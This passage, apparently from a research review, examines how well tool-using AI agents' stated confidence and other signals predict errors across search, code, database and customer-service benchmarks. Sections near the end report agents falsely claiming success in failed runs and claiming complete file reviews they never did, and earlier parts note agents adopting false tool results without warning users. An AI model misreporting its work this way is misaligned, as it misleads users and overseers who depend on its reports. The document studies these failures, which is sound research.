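| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

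At every step, confidence in wrong answers rose with search but fell with code. The difference between the direct and trained versions was statistically significant for both tools. But the trained code agent was still severely overconfident, stating a confidence of almost 0.87 on AIME problems it got wrong.

### Confidence when wrong and calibration

MCIP is calculated only from wrong answers, so it doesn't show how the tool changed accuracy. If a model is about as confident when it is right as when it is wrong, subtracting its accuracy from its MCIP gives a rough estimate of its overall overconfidence. For the trained versions, this estimate can be compared with the ECE that Xuan and colleagues published.

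| Questions | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use | Published ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| MATH-500 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The estimates for the trained versions are close to the published values, so the other estimates are probably close too. Search made the model much less overconfident overall on NQ, because accuracy rose far more than confidence, but it had little effect on overconfidence on HotpotQA. Prompted code use made overconfidence slightly worse on AIME and clearly worse on MATH-500, because accuracy fell more than confidence. Only the trained code agent was better calibrated than the direct version on all three mathematics sets.

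Search and code therefore have opposite effects on confidence in wrong answers, but not on calibration as a whole. Confidence in wrong answers still matters when a system releases every answer above a fixed confidence threshold, because higher confidence lets more errors through.

The code agent's lower confidence in wrong answers also didn't make it better at recognizing them. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.489 on AIME 2024, no better than guessing, although this figure is rough because the set has only 30 problems. Its AUROC was 0.622 on MATH-500, and the trained search agent's was 0.60 on both of its question sets.

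Another result in the same paper weakens the idea that noisy search results cause the overconfidence. In the main search experiments, which used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the trained agent got 34.8% of a set of short factual questions right, with an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, which Xuan and colleagues describe as noisier, it got 76.2% right. Even if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been only 0.238. Finding the answer more often therefore improved calibration far more than any extra noise harmed it.

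### Do visible errors explain the difference?

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback the tools give. A faulty program may crash or produce an error message, which gives the model a reason for doubt. A search nearly always returns results, which often share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may then treat the search itself as evidence that its answer is well researched. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a program can also run without errors and still give a wrong result.

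The pilot can't confirm this explanation because it tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. Even without tools, the model was more confident in its wrong answers to mathematics problems than in its wrong answers to factual questions. The pilot also didn't include a version with similar training but no tools, so some of the change in the trained versions may come from the training itself. The prompted versions avoid that problem, but prompting the model to use code cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%. Such a small model may have struggled to write working programs, and a larger one might respond differently.

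Error messages give some indication of whether an answer is right. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) examined 960 answers to 60 AIME problems from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to run code. All the code ran without error in 60.6% of the correct answers and 36.0% of the wrong ones. Used alone to predict whether an answer is right, error-free code would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Answers were right 49% of the time when all the code ran and 26% of the time when any of it failed.

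So confidence should fall when code crashes but rise only a little when it runs. According to the same work, working code based on faulty reasoning may even do harm, because the model accepts the result and stops checking. An error message, in contrast, can prompt it to revise its approach.

An older comparison by Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, tested LLaMA and OpenAI models on the same questions from five datasets, with the models either reasoning in words or writing a program for an interpreter to run. Writing programs gave better calibration in 75% of cases. This supports the view that code can help, though not by showing the model its errors, since the program's output is normally the final answer and the model doesn't get to react to it. Kabra and colleagues found that prompting styles that produced less varied answers also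 tended to be better calibrated, so lower variety is another possible cause.

If a model stays cautious because it sees errors, an interpreter that returns a wrong number without an error should mislead it about as much as a bad search result. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by altering tool results. On questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the false result 56.4% of the time with search and 33.5% with code. Three of the four GPT models tested adopted it more than 55% of the time with code, although all four could solve at least 85% of the calculations unaided.

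Six models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the interpreter, but only 1.8% when the user supplied it and 3.8% when it appeared as background text in the prompt. For search results, adoption rates were similar or higher without a tool call. The models were apparently more likely to adopt computed numbers because a tool had produced them.

When two Qwen reasoning models gave the interpreter's false number as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and often included the right value. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content included a warning to the user. These tests didn't measure stated confidence, but they show that doubt in an agent's reasoning can be missing from its answer.

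Models can also rely too little on a tool's results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems with code. They found that in every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of the errors occurred when the interpreter returned the right answer but the model kept a wrong one from its own reasoning. An interpreter can't correct a model's confidence in cases where the model disregards the interpreter's results.

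### Benchmarks for web browsing

Evidence from larger systems comes mainly from BrowseComp, an English benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check, and its Chinese counterpart. Both ask systems to state their confidence. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 systems on 289 Chinese questions. It concludes that adding search increases calibration error and reports that BrowseComp found the same trend.

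DeepSeek-R1, the main example, had an accuracy of 23.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 59% without search, compared with 7.6% and 65% with search. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence would equal its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. Search would then have lowered its confidence, and its calibration would have worsened only because its accuracy fell even more.

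The choice of questions also put the search version at a disadvantage. While writing the questions, the annotators tried them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search turned on, and made a question harder if both found the answer easily. This may explain some of DeepSeek's low accuracy with search.

The rest of the results don't support a general rule that search harms calibration:

| System | Web search | Accuracy | ECE |
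|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72% |
| DeepSeek, standard mode | Yes | 4.8% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 27.3% | 59% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 29.1% | 52% |
| Perplexity, research mode | Yes | 22.6% | 53% |
| Doubao, deep search | Yes | 26.0% | 61% |
| Grok 3, research mode | Yes | 12.9% | 39% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 42.9% | 9% |

ECE averaged 67% across the 15 systems without search and 49% across the nine with it. These are different models, so the averages don't show that search improves calibration. If DeepSeek's standard mode ran on DeepSeek-V3, as seems likely, that pair would also go against the trend. Deep Research was the most accurate system and by far the best calibrated, so an agent can rely on search without being badly overconfident.

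The measurements have weaknesses. People operated the search products by hand and copied out their answers, while the other models ran automatically. The grading prompt also treated a missing confidence score as 100%, which would inflate the ECE of a model that often omitted it.

*LoHoSearch* (2026), a harder benchmark for search agents, also had trouble with missing confidences. It reports consistently high calibration errors for newer models. The most accurate of these, GPT-5.5, answered 34.7% of the questions correctly. But the paper doesn't compare these models with versions that can't search.

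### Current frontier models

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has probably produced the best-known calibration figures for leading models. It contains 2,500 expert-level questions, and models state their confidence with each answer. On the August 2025 leaderboard, calibration errors ranged from 34% to 89%. The most accurate model answered 25.3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50%. These errors are root mean squares, which give more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the ECEs from BrowseComp-ZH.

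The exam would also be a poor test of how search affects a model's confidence, because its makers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web and the leaderboard doesn't run each model both with and without tools. No such comparison seems to be available for the leading models of 2026. Their recent calibration results mostly come from agents that had tools throughout.

Even strong coding agents can be very overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks and then estimated their chances of having succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. Gemini's average estimate before starting was 99%, so seeing the finished work lowered its confidence, but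 left it far above its success rate.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on financial research. Six models answered 41 questions three times each, using a command line, Python and a folder of invented company documents. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer; in the other, it also held many irrelevant ones.

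This design changes how hard the search is while keeping the questions and tools the same. Sánchez contrasts two of the models. Adding the irrelevant documents lowered GPT-5.6's accuracy from 82.9% to 78.9% and its average confidence from 98.5% to about 97.7%. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, and its average confidence from about 92% to 88%. Overconfidence grew because both models' confidence fell less than their accuracy. Fable 5 also ran out of its search budget and had to answer anyway in 55% of its attempts with the full folder, which may have lowered its confidence further.

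Fable 5's confidence picked out errors better than GPT-5.6's did. With the full folder, GPT-5.6 gave a confidence of at least 90% for all but five of its 123 answers. Grouping the answers into Sánchez's four confidence ranges gives an AUROC of roughly 0.57 for GPT-5.6 and 0.70 for Fable 5, though exact confidences might give somewhat different values.

Grading errors affect these figures, as they do in tests on single answers. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80%. But the grader sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading reduced the share to about 50%, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from the grader.

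### Calculations, tables and databases

There is little direct evidence on whether running code improves an agent's confidence in numerical answers outside mathematics problems. Much of the related work tests models without tools. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) covers models that answer directly from a table, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) covers financial calculations that models do in written reasoning. The Treasury benchmark covers agents, but its results concern agreement between repeated attempts, not the effect of having tools.

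Database queries are a useful test because they combine calculation with looking things up. Xuan and colleagues group SQL, the standard language for such queries, with code interpreters as tools that help a model verify its work. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, goes further, calling query results "direct, high-fidelity evidence of semantic correctness". In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) claim more modestly that running queries adds useful information to signals based on token probabilities or agreement.

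In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions from a database of intensive-care patients. The agents could run queries, read the results or error messages, and try again. GPT-4o was the strongest of the five models, but 46% of the answers it delivered were still wrong.

A database query can fail in the same way as a search, by returning something that doesn't answer the question. In one case, the question was about a patient's current hospital stay, but the agent's query also included all earlier stays. The database returned a value without an error, and the agent reported it. In another case, the database didn't contain the information needed, so the agent queried an unrelated field about the patient's admission and gave that as its answer. GPT-4o answered about a third of such unanswerable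 questions.

The record of a run can still help detect errors. Song and colleagues trained a monitor on the agents' reasoning, queries, error messages and results. When wrong answers were penalized as much as right ones were rewarded, the monitor raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers from 54% to 69%, but reduced the share of questions answered from 84% to 55%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 39 to 17, and right ones from about 45 to 38. The monitor was trained on thousands of graded runs, so its success doesn't show that the agent itself could identify which answers were doubtful.

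Token probabilities are a weak signal for these agents. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models that could run SQL or Python for up to ten turns. The table compares the AUROC of token probabilities and of two classifiers trained on past runs. One classifier uses observable features of the whole run, such as how token confidence changes between steps, and the other uses the model's hidden states when it chooses actions.

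| Task and model | Token probabilities | Features of the run | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| SQL, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.788 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.711 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.784 |

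For DeepSeek on Python, the recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.002, but their Brier score was 0.230, no better than the 0.229 from predicting the average success rate of 35.6% for every run. The Python tasks involved writing functions, so they provide little evidence about calculating figures from documents.

In financial work, running code can remove some errors, but it doesn't show whether the right figures, such as the correct denominator, went into the calculation. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) attributes 38.8% of its basic system's errors to wrong arithmetic. That is a good reason to use an interpreter, but code that runs correctly won't by itself fix the other 61.2%.

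In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), models' own confidence was only a weak guide to the remaining errors. On one set of financial-report questions, the stronger of two models was confident in 88.9% of its answers. It got 75.0% of those right, and 54.5% of the rest. As a yes-or-no signal, its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.55. The weaker model's AUROC was about 0.62, because it expressed doubt more often and was usually wrong when it did.

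## Scoring completed runs

Many agent tasks have no single answer to check. A customer-service agent that has to cancel a booking succeeds if it cancels the right one and changes nothing else, whatever it writes to the customer. Two studies have tested uncertainty signals on whole runs of this kind, both using τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark with a simulated customer.

The agent in τ²-bench follows a company's written policy, talks to the customer, and uses tools that read or change a database. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, such as cancelling a flight, exchanging a delivered item or getting a phone's mobile data to work. In the telecom tasks, the customer can also change settings on the phone.

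For retail and airline tasks, the grading program repeats the agent's tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the resulting state with the state that the reference actions produce. The run fails if the two states differ at all. In 40 retail tasks, GPT-4.1 also judges whether the agent behaved as required, and in six airline tasks, one of the agent's messages must also contain a particular piece of information. For telecom tasks, programs check the final state of the simulated system.

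### A pilot with two large models

Oh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 attempt each retail and telecom task once. They averaged three signals over each run: the negative log probability of the agent's tokens, the entropy over the most likely tokens, and the agent's stated probability that its current action was correct. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

| Agent and domain | Tasks solved | Token probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
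|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only the three signals for GPT-4.1 on telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi-K2.5's AUROCs on telecom look similar, but it failed only four of the 114 tasks, so those scores depend entirely on how the four failed runs rank against the successful ones.

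The signals also changed similarly over the course of successful and failed runs. On telecom, average uncertainty fell more steeply in failed runs than in successful ones towards the end. The confidence prompt may have contributed to the weak results because it was about the current action, and reliable confidence estimates for single steps don't guarantee a reliable estimate for the whole run.

### How the choice of aggregation rule changes the result

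In a larger comparison, Bouchard and Chauhan tested GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 on all three τ²-bench domains and on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. In the BFCL tasks, an agent makes calls over several exchanges, and a program checks its behaviour against the task's requirements. Each model made one main run per task, always choosing the most probable token, and three more runs with some randomness. Bouchard and Chauhan then measured how well each signal predicted whether the main run succeeded.

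The token-based signals scored only the text of each action, leaving out the agent's reasoning. The main comparison used four rules for combining the scores from separate turns: the mean, the minimum, the first turn's score and the last turn's score. These rules can rank the same runs differently. Suppose one run succeeds with turn scores of 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and another fails with 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80. The successful run has the higher mean and last score, but the failed run has the higher first score and minimum.

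In the actual runs, the rule for combining turns' scores into one score often mattered more than the signal. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the mean of the turns' sequence probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725, while the first turn's sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.228. Reversing the first turn's score would have made it useful for this model, but worse for three of the other four models, whose AUROCs with that score were above 0.5 on the same tasks.

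The best rule also changed between domains. For GPT-4o-mini, the minimum of the length-normalized probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. On telecom, withholding the runs with the lowest scores would have left a lower share of successful runs among the rest than withholding runs at random.

Three token-based scores, four rules and 20 combinations of model and dataset give 240 results, of which 91 are below 0.5. Signals with no value would fall below 0.5 about half the time, so this is only moderately better than chance. Most of the low results could be noise around 0.5, but in 21 cases the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, and 15 of those were on telecom.

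Bouchard and Chauhan also tested several scores modelled on SAUP, which gives more weight to steps where the agent seems to have strayed from its task. The best of them averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, and the same calculation without the weights averaged 0.426, so the poor result comes mainly from the underlying token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan stress that this wasn't a faithful test of SAUP, because their records lacked the separate reasoning text and hand-labelled steps that the full method uses.

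### Measuring agreement between runs

Agreement is easy to define when each run ends in a short answer. For runs that carry out a transaction, Bouchard and Chauhan compared the main run with each of the three extra runs in six ways and averaged the results.

The simplest measure takes only the closing messages and uses an NLI model to estimate how likely they are to contradict each other. Four others compare the types of action, where a type is the name of a tool or a message to the customer. One checks whether the first actions match. Another compares the sets of action types $S_0$ and $S_j$ in the two runs, ignoring order and repetition:

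$$\text{set agreement}=\frac{|S_0\cap S_j|}{|S_0\cup S_j|}.$$

A third compares how often each type occurs as a share of all actions. The fourth takes order into account by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If $d$ is that number and $T_0$ and $T_j$ are the numbers of actions, then

$$\text{sequence agreement}=1-\frac{d}{\max(T_0,T_j)}.$$

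For the sixth measure, a small Gemini model reads both transcripts and judges whether the runs had the same outcome for the customer, without deciding whether that outcome was right.

Suppose that in the main run the agent asks for a booking number, looks up the booking, cancels it and confirms the cancellation. In one extra run, the agent also looks up the customer's profile but cancels the same booking. In another, it takes the same steps as in the main run but cancels the wrong booking.

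| Measure | Extra lookup, same cancellation | Same steps, wrong booking |
|---|---|---|
| Closing messages | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| First action | 1 | 1 |
| Set of actions | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shares of actions | 0.89 | 1 |
| Sequence of actions | 0.80 | 1 |
| Judged outcome | 1 | 0 |

The action measures lower the score for a harmless lookup but miss the wrong cancellation, because they don't account for the arguments the agent passes to each tool. Only the judge scores both cases correctly here.

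No measure was best in every case in the actual runs. On airline tasks, judged outcome reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B, and set agreement reached 0.819 for gpt-oss-20b. Agreement between closing messages reached 0.832 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but was no better than chance for several models on telecom tasks. Comparing first actions was nearly useless on τ²-bench because the first action is almost always a message to the customer.

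Agreement has the same weakness here as for single answers, since an agent can fail the same way every time. Across τ²-bench, the judge found matching outcomes in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs where only one did, and 40% of pairs where neither did. A failed run therefore gets a higher score if the other runs fail too. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of its comparisons were between two failures, and judged outcome had an AUROC of 0.342. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four runs, and set agreement had an AUROC of 0.22.

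The figure for pairs of failures is less certain than the other two. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the databases and found that 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were. But they could check only pairs with at least one success, because two runs that both miss the reference state may have failed in different ways.

They also tested a kind of resampling that uses less compute, keeping GPT-4o-mini's airline conversations fixed and sampling only the next action at each point. The best AUROC was 0.588, compared with 0.647 for judged outcome over whole runs. With only 12 successes among 50 tasks, this difference is too small to show that resampling whole runs is better.

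### Self-report, and which family did best

For self-report, the model read its own transcript up to its last action, the company policy and the tool definitions, but not the hidden task description used for grading. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on the BFCL tasks, 0.61 to 0.85 on telecom, 0.59 to 0.71 on retail, and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline. Success rates don't explain the spread between models. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

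The models were sometimes underconfident. MiniMax-M3's P(True) on airline had an ECE of 0.56. Only 26% of the runs failed, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.26 of that, and the model must often have given successful runs a low probability. The prompt's instruction to count partial completion and skipped confirmations as failures may have contributed to this.

To compare the families, Bouchard and Chauhan took the best variant for each combination of model and dataset and averaged those scores.

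| Family | Variants | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 12 | 0 | 0.628 |
| Self-report | 2 | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | 4 | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement on closing messages | 1 | 3 | 0.603 |
| Judged outcome | 1 | 3 | 0.686 |

These averages favour families with many variants, because they use whichever variant scored best after the results were known. If 12 independent signals were worthless and each had a margin of error of 0.10, which is typical here, the best of them would score about 0.58 on average. The effect is smaller for the token-based variants, which aren't independent, but it is still large. On τ²-bench, choosing the best aggregation in each case gives an average of 0.62, while using the best single rule throughout gives 0.53.

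A developer has to choose one signal in advance, so averages for single signals are more useful. The next table gives these averages across the 15 combinations of model and domain in τ²-bench. The two counts treat shorter runs as more likely to succeed. Their averages and the average for P(True) are calculated from the published results for each combination.

| Signal | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
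|---|---|---|
| Judged outcome | 3 | 0.68 |
| Number of turns | 0 | 0.66 |
| Number of tool calls | 0 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0 | 0.59 |
| Sequence probability of the last turn | 0 | 0.53 |
| Best SAUP-like score | 0 | 0.43 |

Counting turns did better than P(True) and every token-based rule, and nearly as well as repeating each task three times. On airline tasks it averaged 0.71, slightly ahead of judged outcome at 0.69. Using the final length of a run is fair here because all the signals are computed after the run ends. Combining agreement with the turn count might still work better than the turn count alone, but Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test this. Three extra runs may also be too few, since the average for judged outcome rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three and hadn't levelled off.

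### Small samples, wrong grades and simulated customers

Most of the differences between signals in these tests are uncertain. In eight of the 20 combinations, the less common outcome occurred fewer than 20 times, and the typical margin of error for those eight was 0.17. In the airline results, agreement scored higher than self-report for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5-9B.

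Some of the grades are also wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 9.8% of the verdicts they checked on τ²-bench and 20% of those on BFCL. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader required 1628, which included the cancelled flights. In another, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The run counted as a success because the database was unchanged and the grader didn't require the returns.

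If a fifth of the grades were wrong at random and half the runs succeeded, even a perfect signal would have an AUROC of 0.80. MiniMax-M3's P(True) reached 0.85 on the BFCL tasks, where the model succeeded about half the time. The grades in that test were therefore probably more accurate than those in the audit, unless the grading errors matched the model's own errors.

The simulated customer is another source of noise, because a run can fail when the customer gives the wrong information. The customer's side of the conversation is also regenerated in each repeated run, so agreement between runs reflects variation in both the agent and the customer. Success rates also depend on the set-up. Qwen3.5-9B solved 74% of the airline tasks for Bouchard and Chauhan but 60% in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which tests a different score on τ²-bench. That paper leaves out the telecom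 tasks because current agents solve nearly all of them.

Measuring agreement takes three more runs, which roughly quadruple the agent's work. The judge itself costs only about $0.002 per task. The scores also come too late to prevent an error in the main run, since the agent has already changed the database.

Neither study measures the uncertainty of tool results. The tools in τ²-bench use the same simulated database that the grader checks, so a lookup normally returns what the benchmark treats as true. The signals have to detect the agent's mistakes and its misunderstandings with the customer. A high AUROC on these tasks wouldn't show that a signal could detect an outdated web page.

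### Stated confidence in long research tasks

Stated confidence works much better at the end of long web searches. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, ranging from Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters to Kimi K2.6 with a trillion. The agents answered questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, and could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search Google and read web pages. They stated their confidence at every step.

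Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of about 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across combinations of model and question set. It worked better than the mean, minimum or maximum over the run. The token probabilities of the last step were much less reliable, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.85. Li and colleagues also measured agreement over eight runs for two of the models. For those two, stated confidence did better than agreement on both sets of browsing questions but worse on the exam.

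Part of the contrast with τ²-bench probably comes from the task. BrowseComp questions ask for something that meets several conditions, such as a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. An agent that hasn't found such a person by the end of its run has good reason to doubt its answer, while a customer-service agent that has misread the policy may have no sign that anything is wrong.

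The agents' final confidence ranked runs well but was poorly calibrated. It averaged 65%, about twice their success rate, and the ECE was 0.342. A threshold can still be useful. Flagging runs with final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

The same threshold was nearly useless halfway through a run. It flagged almost every run, and 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. No signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 when runs were 90% complete. Combining several signals in a trained classifier didn't help.

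Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. Agents explicitly abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of the BrowseComp runs, and did so 8.5 times per run on average. Early confidence then refers to a search that has no bearing on the final answer. They found that the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed under 0.15 before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. However, steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence would be more informative anyway.

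Results on programming tasks fit the explanation better. Agents change direction less often on TerminalBench, where they work in a command line and their actions alter files. Halfway through those tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. An agent that has damaged its files may be unable to recover, so low confidence at that point is more relevant to the outcome.

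Seeing more of a run doesn't always improve an agent's judgment of it. On the software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, models' estimates before starting work tended to rank the tasks better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant.

### Do agents report their own success accurately?

Users rarely see a confidence score with an agent's closing message, which may say, for example, that a refund is on its way. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared closing messages with the outcomes of 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a claim of success, 44% ended with an admission of failure or a handover, and the rest were unclear. The share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success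 ranged from 13% to 79% across models and was highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

The claims are still informative, because most runs succeed. If all 8,146 successful runs had ended with a claim of success, 93% of the claims would have been true, compared with an overall success rate of 82%. But a user who relies on the message alone cannot tell which claims are false.

Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. Advani suggests that this is because the telecom customer can check whether the phone works. This is plausible, but telecom differs from airline and retail in other ways too.

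Language models that read the transcripts were poor at telling the false claims from the true ones. Advani tried five models with five prompts, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task description. The models rated a run as more successful when the agent ended with confident language, whether or not it had succeeded. The same bias may limit P(True) on τ²-bench, since the model there reads a transcript that contains its own assurances. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on graded runs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks.

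Newer models also misreport work that is easy to verify. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of proofs. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, and the prompt asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

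By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the gap. The table shows six of the models, and its last three columns give shares of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
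|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

At least 53% of the agents' claims of a complete review were false. This minimum assumes that every agent that covered all the files said so. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

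Finding these errors doesn't require an outside source, because the agent's record shows which files it opened. A short program can compare that record with the list of files, which is more reliable than asking the agent how confident it is. This check wouldn't reveal whether the agent understood what it read or whether the files were correct.

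## Attempts to repair the signals

Training usually gives an agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of its stated confidence, so the agent loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Some researchers have changed the reward, and others have trained separate programs to predict from the record of a run whether it succeeded. A third group has agents ask the user about unclear requests.

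### Rewards for honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues, who had found overconfidence with both search and code, made the reward depend on the agent's stated confidence as well as its answer. Let $h$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their rewards subtracts a Brier penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$R=h-\lambda(q-h)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

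$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\lambda\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p-\lambda p(1-p)-\lambda(q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term contains $q$. It is zero when $q=p$ and negative otherwise, so for any positive weight the agent earns most by stating the true probability.

The weight $\lambda$ also affects how much the agent gains from being right. At stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1-\lambda+2\lambda q$ more than a wrong one. With a weight of 1, this difference is $2q$, which falls from 2 at full confidence to 0 at zero confidence, where both answers earn 0. On a hard question, the agent can therefore guarantee itself a reward of 0 by writing anything and stating zero confidence. An agent that states its true chance of success $p$ still gains by being right more often, because its average reward is $p^2$. But raising $p$ from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. With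 a weight of 1/3, this adds 0.07.

Xuan and colleagues also designed a margin-separated reward, which keeps right and wrong answers apart at every confidence:

$$R=h\big[1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)\big]-(1-h)\,\beta_2q^2.$$

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The slope of the average reward in $q$ is $2\beta_1p(1-q)-2\beta_2(1-p)q$, which is zero at

$$q^*=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}.$$

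For an uncertain answer, this equals $p$ only if $\beta_1=\beta_2$. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, the agent would do best to state 67% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

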